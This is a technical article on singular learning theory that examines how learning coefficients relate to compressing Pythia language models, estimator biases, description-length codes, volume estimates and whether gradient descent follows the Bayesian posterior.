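If the network instead outputs probabilities that vary smoothly with its weights, the set of best parameters usually has zero volume. Suppose the log odds of label 1 equal a single weight w, with a uniform prior from −1 to 1. After thresholding, every positive w computes the function "always 1", so P(f) = 1/2 and the penalty is one bit for any amount of data. But if the network outputs the probabilities and the true value is w = 0.5, then λ = 1/2, and the leading term of the penalty, ½ log₂ n, is about 10 bits for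 a million data points.

In a network that outputs probabilities, both costs occur together. We can group its parameters by the function f that they compute after thresholding. The contribution of each group to the evidence is P(f) times the average likelihood within the group. Where Watanabe's formula applies within the group, its free energy is therefore

−log P(f) + nL_f + λ_f log n + lower-order terms,

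where L_f is the lowest loss in the group and λ_f is the learning coefficient of the model restricted to that group. The first term does not depend on n, so it belongs to the bounded part that the asymptotic formula leaves out.

Two functions can agree on every input that occurs in the data and so reach the same loss. The one with the larger P(f) can then be favored at first but lose to the one with the smaller learning coefficient as the amount of data grows, as with other differences in the bounded term. Counting how often each function appears in random draws of the parameters would reveal only the initial advantage.

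Thresholding removes the growing term only if the set of inputs is finite. For example, if x is a real number between 0 and 1 and the label is 1 whenever x exceeds w, the parameters with an error rate below ε lie within ε of the true threshold. Their volume is proportional to ε, so the exponent is 1 and the penalty grows like log n. Mingard and colleagues avoid this by defining a function by its labels on a fixed set of training and test images.

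For the networks with seven binary inputs, the extrapolated Zipf's law implies that −log₂ P(f) differs by up to 128 bits between functions. With a million data points, two learning coefficients would have to differ by more than 6 to outweigh a 128-bit difference.

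## Compressing language models and comparing the result with the learning coefficient

Language models are too large to calculate their learning coefficients or to count how often random weights produce the same function, but researchers can compress a trained model and measure how much worse it predicts. If models with lower local learning coefficients (LLCs) have shorter descriptions, they should also tolerate more compression. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on the Pythia language models, in the same work as their theorem on two-part codes.

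### Rounding the weights

Pythia is a family of openly released models whose developers trained every size on the same text in the same order and saved checkpoints during training. Urdshals and colleagues used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 training steps.

Their main compression method rounds each weight to one of a few evenly spaced values. They choose a limit r and an even number n_q, set any weight beyond ±r to the nearer of r and −r, and round the rest to the nearest multiple of r/(n_q/2 − 1). For example, with r = 0.3 and n_q = 8, the allowed values are −0.3, −0.2 and so on up to 0.3. A weight of 0.17 becomes 0.2, and a weight of 0.45 becomes 0.3. There are n_q − 1 allowed values, so storing a weight takes about log₂ n_q bits. For each n_q, they search for the r that gives the lowest loss after rounding.

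The critical n_q is the smallest n_q that keeps the increase in loss within a tolerance ε, which they set at 0.5 nats per token. A higher critical n_q means the model is less compressible. Half a nat is a large tolerance, since a loss increase of that size multiplies the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 0.61. They chose it because the loss curves bend sharply near that point, and other tolerances gave curves of much the same shape.

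They estimated the LLC with the sampling method that Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, with nβ set to 30 and a penalty of 150 times the squared distance from the checkpoint. The sampler adapts each weight's step size to its recent gradients. Each estimate used four sampling runs of 200 steps, or 100 steps for models with at least a billion weights. For the largest model, one estimate took about 3.5 hours on an H200 graphics processor.

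The critical n_q rose with the estimated LLC. Within each model, a straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variation in the critical n_q across the selected checkpoints (R² ≥ 0.98). When Urdshals and colleagues instead set r to the largest weight in the model, the critical n_q still rose with the LLC, but straight lines fitted less well. They suggest that the optimised limit makes rounding a better probe of the loss close to the checkpoint.

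### Factorisation, noise and pruning

The other compression methods gave weaker results. Factorisation writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple components and drops the smallest ones. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix reduced to 250 components needs about 500,000 numbers instead of a million. Urdshals and colleagues factorised some of the middle layers, never two in a row, and recorded the smallest share of the original parameter count that kept the loss increase within 0.5. This share mostly rose with the LLC, as expected. In Pythia-6.9B it levelled off late in training, possibly because by then that model's loss curve bends at an increase of 1 to 1.5 nats. The share was always close to 1 in the smallest models, because most of their weights are in the embedding matrices, which the team did not factorise.

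They also added random noise to the weights and looked for the noise level that raised the loss by 0.5. When the noise was proportional to each weight, models with higher LLCs mostly tolerated less of it. When the noise was the same size for all weights, they found no such simple relation. They suspect that changes in the size of the weights during training affected this result. Rescaling weights can change a network's tolerance for fixed noise without changing its function. For example, if a normalisation layer cancels the overall scale of some weights, doubling them leaves the outputs the same but doubles the noise they can tolerate.

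For pruning, the researchers removed randomly chosen attention heads and retrained the rest of the model for 1,000 steps at a tenth of the original learning rate. They did not compare pruning with the LLC because the resulting loss curves were so uneven. Retraining also moves the weights away from the checkpoint, so even smooth curves would have been a less direct test of the volume around it.

### The predicted number of bits per weight

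Urdshals and colleagues support the comparison with an informal argument from the volume law. Rounding divides the space of d weights into cubic cells with sides of length h and volume h^d. If a whole cell around the trained parameters is to have an excess loss of at most ε, its volume cannot exceed the volume V(ε) of the good parameters. Leaving out constants and logarithms, V(ε) is ε^λ, so the largest permissible cell has

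h^d = ε^λ, or h = ε^(λ/d).

The number of levels per weight is proportional to 1/h, which gives

bits per weight = log₂ n_q = (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

For a fixed tolerance, the number of bits therefore rises linearly with λ. But the number of bits is the logarithm of n_q, and Urdshals and colleagues fitted their straight lines to n_q. The high R² doesn't show whether n_q or its logarithm is linear in the LLC, because the two are hard to distinguish over a small range. If n_q doubled over the fitted range, a straight line fitted to log n_q against evenly spaced values of n_q would have an R² of 0.99.

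The size of the prediction is a more serious problem. With ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula predicts λ/d bits per weight, or λ bits for the entire model. The estimated LLCs are in the hundreds. For λ = 300 and 1.4 billion weights, the prediction is about 0.0000002 bits per weight. The rounding scheme cannot represent such a low rate. At n_q = 2 the only allowed value is zero, and the next setting, n_q = 4, takes up to 2 bits per weight.

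In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) later rounded the weights of three Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using a separate scale for each output channel. The loss rose a lot at 3 bits but only a little at 4 bits or more. Their 3-bit and 4-bit grids have 7 and 15 values, which correspond to n_q = 8 and n_q = 16. These figures are only a rough guide to the critical n_q, because the loss was measured on mathematics, code and question answering instead of general text. Still, both are more than ten million times the prediction for the largest model.

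Errors in the LLC estimates cannot by themselves explain this gap, because the formula gives only half a bit per weight even for a regular model, where λ = d/2.

The formula also predicts that changes in the LLC have almost no effect on n_q. Raising n_q from 10 to 12 takes an extra 0.26 bits per weight, so in a model with a billion weights, λ would have to rise by about 260 million. The estimated LLCs are nowhere near that large, so the observed slope must have another explanation.

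A large part of the discrepancy comes from the constants that the derivation leaves out. If the volume law is V(ε) = cε^λ and each weight has a range of width R, the number of bits per weight is

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε) + (1/d) log₂(R^d/c).

For a fixed model, the second term becomes unimportant as ε shrinks to zero, but at ε = 0.5 it can easily be the larger one. If the constant c is R^d/8^d, for example, the second term is 3 bits per weight, whatever the value of λ. This term comes from the constant factor in the prior mass, which the LLC does not measure. Without this constant, the prediction also depends on the unit of loss. A tolerance of 0.5 nats is 0.72 bits, and using 0.72 for ε cuts the predicted number of bits per weight roughly in half.

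### Cubic cells and long thin regions

The formula would be unreliable even with the constants restored, because a cell with the right volume can have the wrong shape. Urdshals and colleagues describe the volume condition as a surrogate for requiring the cell to lie inside the region of good parameters.

Suppose the excess loss of a model with two weights is K = w₁², and both weights run from −1 to 1. With a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁴, the good parameters form a strip 0.02 wide and 2 long, with an area of 0.04. A square with the same area has sides of 0.2, ten times the width of the strip. Rounding to square cells of that size can move w₁ by 0.1 and raise the excess loss to 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. Square cells small enough to keep the rounded weights within the strip require about 100 levels per weight, while the volume condition suggests 10.

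The error grows with the number of irrelevant weights. Let K be the sum of the squares of k weights in a model with d weights, so that λ = k/2. Rounding with spacing h gives each weight a mean squared error of h²/12, so the average excess loss is kh²/12. Setting this equal to ε gives a spacing of √(12ε/k), and the number of levels across the range from −1 to 1 is then

2/h = √(2λ/(3ε)).

The number of levels required does not depend on the total number of weights. With ε = 0.5, λ = 150 requires about 14 levels and λ = 600 about 28, even if the model has billions of other weights that do not matter. In this example, rounding becomes harder as λ rises, including at LLCs of the size reported for Pythia. This mechanism could produce a real connection between compressibility and the LLC that has little to do with the formula.

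The example does not show that the connection exists in Pythia, because the number of levels also depends on how steeply the loss rises. If K is multiplied by 100, λ stays the same but rounding needs ten times as many levels.

In a real network, the irrelevant directions usually do not line up with individual weights. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) compares two ways of finding redundancy in small regression networks: removing weights or units, and identifying combinations of weights that hardly affect the outputs. Removal finds less redundancy, which suggests that the redundant directions mix many weights. Rounding each weight separately also makes poor use of these directions, because it disturbs the combinations that do affect the outputs.

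Better methods round the weights so that the errors partly cancel in a layer's output. Cheng and colleagues also found that at 3 bits, the loss depends on how many weights share a scale. The critical n_q therefore depends on both the model and the rounding method. A more efficient method could compress the same model further without changing its LLC.

### What the LLC estimates measure in large models

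The comparison also depends on how accurately the estimator measures the learning coefficient at these settings. Its estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, which Urdshals and colleagues call unrealistic. When they compare checkpoints of one model, they assume that the estimation errors don't change much during training.

Tests on models with known coefficients give some support for this. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested several samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. The type of sampler that Urdshals and colleagues used was among the most accurate, and it usually ranked parameters in the right order over a wide range of step sizes. But in smaller networks, it systematically overestimated the LLC at typical best parameters, as opposed to the most degenerate ones. For a small language model, Hitchcock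 and Hoogland could check only whether the estimates were stable.

The step size is another source of error. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that this kind of estimator is probably biased by an amount that depends on the step size, even with unlimited sampling. Urdshals and colleagues used step sizes from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest, so comparing LLCs across model sizes is particularly unsafe.

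The sampler also explores large increases in loss, whereas the learning coefficient is defined in the limit of small ones. In Watanabe's theory, β is 1/log n, which makes nβ about 72,000 for a million data points. Urdshals and colleagues could not get stable estimates with this setting, so they used nβ = 30. The estimate is then 30 times the average rise in loss, so an LLC of 150 corresponds to a rise of 5 nats per token, if the loss is a per-token average as in their definition. That rise is ten times the tolerance in the rounding tests and nearly half the 10.8-nat loss from guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens.

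The penalty on distance has an effect of its own, which a simple case makes clear. Suppose the excess loss in one direction is ½aw², where a is the curvature. This direction contributes ½ to the true LLC for any positive a. With the penalty, the sampled values of w have a variance of 1/(30a + 300), so the contribution to the estimate is

a/(2(a + 10)).

A direction with curvature 100 contributes 0.45 to the estimate, one with curvature 1 contributes 0.05, and one with curvature 0.1 contributes 0.005. So the estimate mainly counts directions with curvature of around 10 or more. If all curvatures are far below 10, the estimate is about one twentieth of the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures.

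The same trace determines how much fine rounding raises the loss. If the rounding errors are independent and the spacing is h, the average increase is h²/24 times the trace. So when the curvature increases during training, the estimated LLC and the critical n_q can rise together even if the true exponent stays the same. This quadratic approximation is crude when the loss rises by several nats, but it shows that the two measurements can be correlated for reasons unrelated to the learning coefficient.

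*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) describes a related problem with checkpoints that are not local minima, which are common in the middle of training. If the loss is linear with gradient g, it has no curvature, but the estimator still gives a negative value that depends on the penalty strength. With the Pythia settings, this value is −3‖g‖². Cai therefore treats such a measurement as a response at a particular scale and uses the term "learning coefficient" only for the limit at a true minimum.

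### Training time as a common cause

Even if both measurements are accurate, the LLC might predict compressibility only because it indicates how long the model has trained. In most of the Pythia models, the estimated LLC rises smoothly with training time, and the critical n_q rises too. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the critical n_q against the training step gives curves similar to those from plotting it against the LLC.

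High R² values are easy to obtain here because any two quantities that rise smoothly during training could fit a straight line closely. For example, the logarithm of the training step t and the power t^0.3 increase at quite different rates, but a linear fit between them has an R² of about 0.98 for points evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale between 2,000 and 90,000 steps.

Urdshals and colleagues also excluded all checkpoints after step 90,000, more than a third of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, because of apparent instability in the original training. At step 90,000 itself, their rounding procedure failed for the models with 14 and 70 million weights, and the LLC estimate for the 14-million-weight model was very large. They fitted lines to the remaining data only over ranges of checkpoints where the relation looked linear, so the R² of at least 0.98 applies to those ranges and not to the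 whole of training.

The models with 14 to 70 million weights could be the most informative, because their estimated LLC does not rise smoothly. If the critical n_q had the same irregularities, a shared upward trend could not explain the match. One could test this with the existing measurements by removing the trend over time from both quantities and correlating what is left. Cheng and colleagues used the final checkpoints of three larger Pythia models in their rounding tests, so a new study could probably also extend the comparison beyond step 90,000.

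Training time may in turn be a stand-in for the learning rate, the size of the steps that training takes. Pythia's developers lowered the learning rate throughout the period that Urdshals and colleagues studied. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) examined how the learning rate affects compression. They used GPTQ, a more sophisticated rounding method, on hundreds of checkpoints from several families of language models. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the rounding error rose quickly at first, then changed little over about ten trillion tokens of training at a constant learning rate. It rose sharply once the developers began lowering the rate.

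Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues confirmed the pattern in controlled experiments on models with 160 million weights. Models trained on about 10 to 100 billion tokens had similar rounding errors after the learning rate had fallen. The trace of the Hessian was also stable at a constant learning rate and rose abruptly as the rate fell. These results make curvature a plausible alternative to the learning coefficient as an explanation for the rounding error, especially since curvature can also raise the LLC estimate. They do not claim to have shown that curvature causes the error.

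### Matched models

A better test would compare models with the same training time and loss but different LLCs. If the LLC matters for compression, the models with higher LLCs should need more levels. If the original correlation came only from training time, there should be no consistent difference.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues have already trained suitable models. They followed Pythia's specifications and varied only the peak learning rate. Models with peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 reached similar losses, but the one with the higher rate degraded less when its weights were rounded to 3 or 4 bits. The researchers did not estimate the LLC. According to Urdshals and colleagues, Lau and colleagues had earlier found that changing the learning rate affects the LLC as one would expect of a complexity measure. Nobody appears to have measured both effects of the learning rate in the same models.

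Such a study would also have to separate the LLC from curvature, because higher learning rates led to smaller Hessian traces. It could do this by repeating the LLC estimates with weaker penalties on distance. In the quadratic example, the contribution of every curved direction approaches ½ as the penalty weakens, so a difference that comes only from curvature should shrink, while a difference in the number of constrained directions should remain. The study could also use the long periods of training at a constant learning rate. If the LLC kept rising during such a period while the rounding error stayed flat, the linear relation found in Pythia would not hold in general.

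As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study of this kind and no independent replication of the comparison between the LLC and compression in Pythia. Anyone attempting either would need to check the model files first, because Cheng and colleagues found that the versions of Pythia-2.8B published for steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 contain identical weights. A replication that used these files would measure the same network three times. Urdshals and colleagues presumably had different files, since they report an LLC that rises smoothly with training for this model.

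## Other measurements of description length and volume in trained networks

The comparison on the Pythia models relied on LLC estimates of uncertain accuracy. Researchers can also measure a network's description length, or the volume of parameter space where networks behave like it, without the LLC. These methods do not all rank networks in the same order.

### Noisy weights and flat minima

In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed training networks to minimise the combined description length of the weights and the data. Their method adds random noise to the weights. A weight that tolerates a lot of noise needs few bits to describe, because only its rough value matters. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that networks generalise better at "flat minima", where the error stays small throughout a large surrounding region.

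Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that flatness can change while the function stays the same. Suppose a network outputs w₁w₂x and the true function is x, so that K = (w₁w₂ − 1)² in suitable units. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give the true function exactly, but the largest curvature of K is 4 at the first point and about 200 at the second. ReLU networks allow the same kind of rescaling between layers.

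*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) answers this objection with the LLC, which does not change under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates. The LLC is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Estimates of the LLC do depend on the coordinates, because the sampler penalises distance in the original weights. With the settings used for Pythia, the quadratic approximation gives an estimate of 0.14 at (1, 1) and 0.48 at (10, 0.1).

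### Variational and prequential codes

The variational code makes the idea of noisy weights precise. The sender chooses a distribution β over the weights, draws one setting from it, encodes that setting under a shared prior α, and then encodes the labels with the resulting network. Once the receiver has decoded everything, they can work out β and recover the random bits that the sender used for the draw. Those bits can carry another message, so the net length is

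D(β‖α) + the average code length of the labels under β.

The code is shortest when β is the Bayesian posterior, and its length then equals that of the mixture code. Any other β lengthens the code by β's divergence from the posterior. Shaw and colleagues extended their asymptotic guarantee for transformers to variational codes, again with a suitably constructed prior.

A prequential code sends the labels in blocks without encoding the network's weights. The sender trains a network on the labels sent so far, uses it to encode the next block, and then trains again with that block included. The receiver has the inputs and the same training program, including its random seed, so it can repeat every step. The total code length is the sum of the network's log loss on each block before it trains on that block. This procedure follows the point-by-point version of the mixture code but replaces Bayesian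 averaging with ordinary training.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares these codes on the labels of 60,000 MNIST digits and 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Code | MNIST, thousands of bits | CIFAR-10, thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|
| Same length for every class | 199 | 166 |
| 32 bits per weight, without the labels | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Variational | 22 to 24 | 89 |
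| Prequential | 4.1 | 45 |

The network with the shortest variational code for CIFAR-10 was small and classified fewer than 67% of new photographs correctly, while the network with the shortest prequential code classified 93% correctly. Ranking the networks by variational code length would therefore have put the worse classifier first.

In regular models, the mixture and prequential codes have the same leading term, so Blier and Ollivier had no obvious reason to expect such a large gap. They suggest that their distributions β may have been far from the posterior, or that the exact mixture code may itself be long. For β they used Gaussians with independent weights, which can fit a curved valley badly.

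The prequential code has its own bias, because its length does not include knowledge built into the training procedure. The best CIFAR-10 network also trained on altered copies of the photographs, which builds in the fact that such alterations don't change the label. Large networks also predict poorly at first. After about 1,000 labels, this network encoded each new label in fewer bits than the equal-length code did, but its total did not fall below that code's until 5,000 labels.

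### Separating the model from the data

A prequential code describes the labels and the network together. To isolate the network's part of the code length, researchers subtract the code length of the labels under the final network, which some measure on training data and others on new data.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use the training data to compute a quantity they call the regret. Per label, it is the average loss of earlier networks on data new to them, minus the final network's training loss. Under an assumption that nobody can check directly for real networks, they prove that the expected regret is at least the expected description length of the trained weights, in a code based on how the training procedure distributes them. In 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test loss and training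 loss. Much of this agreement follows from the definitions, because both quantities subtract the same training loss from a loss on new data.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the test loss instead. They developed their measure for fine-tuned language models, to help distinguish teaching a new capability from eliciting one that the model already has. The measure differs greatly from regret for a network that memorises. Suppose a network memorises 10,000 random binary labels. Each label takes about one bit to encode before the network trains on it and none afterwards, so the regret is about 10,000 bits, which indicates a very complex network. On new data the network still needs at least one bit per label, so the excess description length is about zero or negative, which indicates that the network has learned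 nothing that generalises.

Language models often see each piece of text only once during pretraining, so the loss on each new batch is close to a test loss. The description length of the trained model is then roughly the area between the loss curve and its final level. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* uses this estimate, as do Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. "Epiplexity" is their name for the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. They call the estimate a heuristic, because subtracting one upper bound from another does not give an upper bound.

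Their experiments with cellular automata show that this area can differ greatly between rules whose programs have almost the same length. In these automata, each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so eight bits specify any rule. Language models quickly learned to predict rule 15 and made no progress on rule 30, so the area was small for both. On rule 54 they kept improving with more computation, and the area was large.

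The area under the excess-loss curve can also grow much faster than λ log n. If the excess loss after t data points is λ/t, going from a billion points to ten billion increases the area by about 12%. If the excess loss is instead proportional to t^(−0.3), the same increase in data makes the area five times as large. In the second case, no single λ describes the model's share of the description length at every data size.

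### Requential codes

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) constructs an explicit code for a trained model. A student model generates candidate batches of text using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce. A teacher model, usually one trained on real data, picks a batch so that the chosen text follows the teacher's distribution, and the student trains on it. The code only has to specify which candidate the teacher picked, which takes about D(teacher‖student) bits plus a small overhead. The receiver can then repeat the student's training without the teacher.

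When the two models agree, a batch takes almost no bits to encode, even if the text is unpredictable. The total length does not depend directly on the number of weights. It was about one bit per weight for compute-optimal language models, whose size and training data give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Finzi and colleagues found that the area under the loss curve was typically several times larger than the requential length, but the two correlated well across data sets.

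Qiu and colleagues also found that, at equal loss, larger models had shorter requential codes. Rounding to a fixed number of bits per weight gives the opposite ranking.

### Estimating the volume directly

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the prior mass at a fixed tolerance, including the constant factor that the LLC leaves out. They start from the trained weights and move in a random direction until the network's predictions diverge from the original predictions by 0.01 nats on average. The distance moved is the radius r in that direction. For a network with d weights and a uniform prior, the volume is proportional to the average of r^d over all directions. They mainly use the Gaussian distribution of the initial weights as the prior, because some directions never change the predictions and the volume under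 a uniform prior would be infinite.

For the Pythia model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability of drawing a network this similar at random is 10^(−360,000,000). The negative logarithm of this probability is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight.

That is more than the 32 bits per weight of an ordinary model file. One reason could be that training moves weights into regions where the Gaussian prior has a low density. Another is that the method almost always underestimates the volume. Suppose the region has radius 1 along half its axes and radius 10 along the others. Its radius in a typical random direction is about 1.4, while a ball of the same volume would have a radius of 3.2. In 31 million dimensions, an estimate based on typical directions would be too small by 11 million orders of magnitude. The exact average over all directions gives the correct volume because it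 includes a few rare directions with much larger radii, but a sample of 1,000 directions will almost certainly miss them.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for this. They find these directions with gradient statistics that the Adam optimiser collects during training. This raised the estimates, which means they improved, because the probability of overestimating by m orders of magnitude is at most 10^(−m). It is still unclear how close the estimates are to the true values.

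The estimated volume fell as Pythia trained, so the model's description length rose. The researchers also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, one of them "poisoned" by a training term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. The poisoned network generalised worse and ended with the smaller volume. But for much of training, until about step 30,000, it had the larger volume, probably because the extra term slowed its learning.

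When the researchers varied the tolerance ε, the estimated volume shrank roughly like ε^(d/2), as in a regular model, although published LLCs are far below d/2. They suggest that the difference comes from their measure of similarity or from the Gaussian prior, but the sampling method could also produce it. If half the weights had no effect and the loss were quadratic in the others, the true prior mass would shrink like ε^(d/4). But almost every random direction changes some weights that matter, so the region's radius in that direction would be proportional to √ε and the estimate would shrink like ε^(d/2). The measured exponent is therefore weak evidence against a low LLC.

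### Numerical error bounds

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. They adjusted a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights to minimise the bound, which is close to minimising the length of a variational code.

Later work on language models mostly measures description length by the size of a compressed file. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, 2024) credit Sanae Lotfi and colleagues with the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models. Lotfi and colleagues trained the models in a restricted set of weights to make them easy to compress. The bound has the same form as Alquier's for M candidates, with ℓ + 2 log ℓ in place of log M, where ℓ is the length of the compressed model in nats. With 20 training tokens per weight and 4 bits per weight,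 the square-root term in the bound is about 0.26 if we treat the tokens as independent. At one bit per weight, it falls to 0.13.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, replaced the square-root bound with one that accounts for the variance of the loss. The number of weights per token stays constant as compute-optimal models grow, but the loss varies less and rounding does less damage, so the bound improves. The requential code gives even lower bounds for models with billions of weights. According to Qiu and colleagues, these bounds are lower than those based on 4-bit rounding, even assuming that rounding does no damage.

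Other recent bounds concern training after pretraining. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) encodes only the change from the pretrained model, which can take a far shorter code than encoding all the weights. Its bound therefore measures how much the new training added and leaves out the complexity of the pretrained model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) adapts a Catoni-style bound to models that grade text. The bound's free constant can be optimised on the training data without a penalty.

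A lower bound does not always mean a simpler network, since it can also come from more data or a sharper inequality.

### Complexity that rises and then falls

DeMoss and colleagues tracked the compressed size of networks during grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. They trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113, using 20% or 30% of all possible equations. To measure complexity, they replaced the weight matrices with simpler approximations, rounded the result and compressed it with bzip2. They searched for the approximation and rounding that gave the smallest file while changing the loss by less than a tolerance, usually 1 nat.

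The compressed size rose while the networks memorised and fell as they began to generalise. Networks without regularisation never generalised, and their compressed size stayed high. The pattern held for several tolerances, but it depended on good compression. The size of the raw weights under bzip2 barely changed. Rounding without the matrix approximation did not reveal the pattern on addition and subtraction in networks trained with weight decay.

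The lowest complexities came from a regulariser that adds noise to the weights and penalises matrices that are hard to approximate. This regulariser makes networks easier to compress by the same method used to measure their complexity, so part of the fall in their complexity could come from the regulariser's effect on the measurement.

The files were also too large to give a useful error bound. Addition had about 2,550 training equations, so the square-root term in the bound is below 1 only if the file is smaller than about 920 bytes. That is less than 0.04 bits for each of the network's roughly 200,000 weights.

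The length of a requential code could not show such a fall, because it adds up the bits needed for every training step. Even after the network has found a simpler solution, the total still includes the bits used for memorising. DeMoss and colleagues' measure can be lower for the final network than for an earlier checkpoint, but the requential code length for the same training run cannot.

Their data would allow a comparison with the volume law. They fitted a straight line to the compressed size of the final networks as a function of log ε. An ideal volume code would have a length of about λ log(1/ε) plus a constant, so its slope against log(1/ε) would be λ. They did not estimate the LLC, and the slope for a real compressor also depends on how it rounds the weights. Cullen and colleagues tracked the LLC during grokking, but in different networks.

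There seems to be no published study that applies several of these methods and the LLC to the same set of networks.

| Method | Quantity measured | Dependence on data size n | Comparison with the LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational code | Labels and noisy weights together | Grows with n; the weights' share is about λ log n at best | None known |
| Prequential code | Labels, with the network implied | Grows with n, even after learning stops, if labels are noisy | None known |
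| Regret, or area above the final loss | Estimate of the network's share of the prequential code | Usually grows with n | None known |
| Excess description length | Part of the prequential code that helps on new data | Usually grows with n; near zero for random labels | None known |
| Requential code | Explicit code for a student model | Grows while teacher and student differ | None known |
| Local volume | Prior mass of networks with similar predictions | Only through the trained weights | Exponent near d/2, against far lower published LLCs for other networks |
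| Compression bound | Upper limit on test loss | Penalty depends on code length divided by n | None known |
| DeMoss and colleagues' complexity | Smallest file within a loss tolerance | Only through the trained weights | None known |

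## Training experiments in which several solutions compete

The Bayesian posterior favours solutions with a low loss and a low learning coefficient. Gradient descent starts at one random point and moves downhill, so it might find a different solution. Several groups have set up tasks with more than one good solution and recorded which one training finds. When the solutions fit the training data equally well, complexity might explain the result. When training moves from one solution to another that fits better, a rising local learning coefficient (LLC) shows only that training reached a more complex solution with a lower loss.

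### Why training might follow the posterior

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of the data, so its steps are noisy. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) compares it with Langevin dynamics, which moves downhill while adding equal random noise in every direction. At the right noise level, a long enough Langevin run samples parameters from the posterior, so it spends time near each minimum in proportion to the evidence for that minimum. SGD would do the same if its noise were constant and equal in all directions, but it generally isn't. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes a more limited case, in which SGD with a constant step size moves around one optimum and, with suitable settings, approximately samples the posterior there.

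Neither argument is enough to predict which solution an ordinary training run will reach, because getting from one solution to another across a region of high loss can take far longer than anyone trains a network.

### Counting the functions that training finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared how often training finds each function with that function's Bayesian posterior probability. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and learned from 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They defined a function by the labels it gives to 100 test images, so about 10³⁰ functions were compatible with the training data. They trained the network a million times from random starting points, stopping each run once it made no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared. They estimated the posterior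 by drawing a million samples from the Gaussian process approximation to the network.

A common function's probability under SGD and its posterior probability typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. Other architectures, data sets and optimisers gave similar results, but the agreement was looser where the posterior required a further approximation.

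Some agreement between SGD and the posterior is to be expected, because any two good classifiers tend to fail on the same ambiguous images. Results from the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent with very small steps in an infinitely wide network, suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The kernel's average error was 1.69%, close to SGD's 1.88% and the posterior's 1.61%, but the functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's probability.

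The experiment counts two algorithms that give the same labels as one function, so it can't show which of them training prefers. A factor of ten is also large compared with the effect of a small difference in learning coefficient. With 10,000 data points, a difference of only 0.25 changes the posterior odds tenfold.

The training settings also affected test error, even though every run fitted the training data perfectly. With the Adam optimiser, the average test error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images and 2.67% for batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for the larger batches reduced the error to 2.14%.

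The optimiser and the posterior agreed much less when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. The functions found by both methods then accounted for 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of the optimiser's, and the average error was 13.4% for trained networks and 5.8% for the posterior. The researchers suggest that training follows volume only when the volumes of competing functions differ enormously, and random labels reduce those differences.

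### Replacing gradient descent with random search

In guess and check, researchers draw random weights until they find a set that fits every training example. In 2022 Chiang and colleagues reported that networks found this way generalised about as well as trained ones. They proposed the "volume hypothesis", that weights which generalise well fill most of the region with low training loss. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the result also holds with a different loss function, but not with an "unbiased learner", an architecture without the usual preference for simple functions. The effect therefore depends on how weights map to functions.

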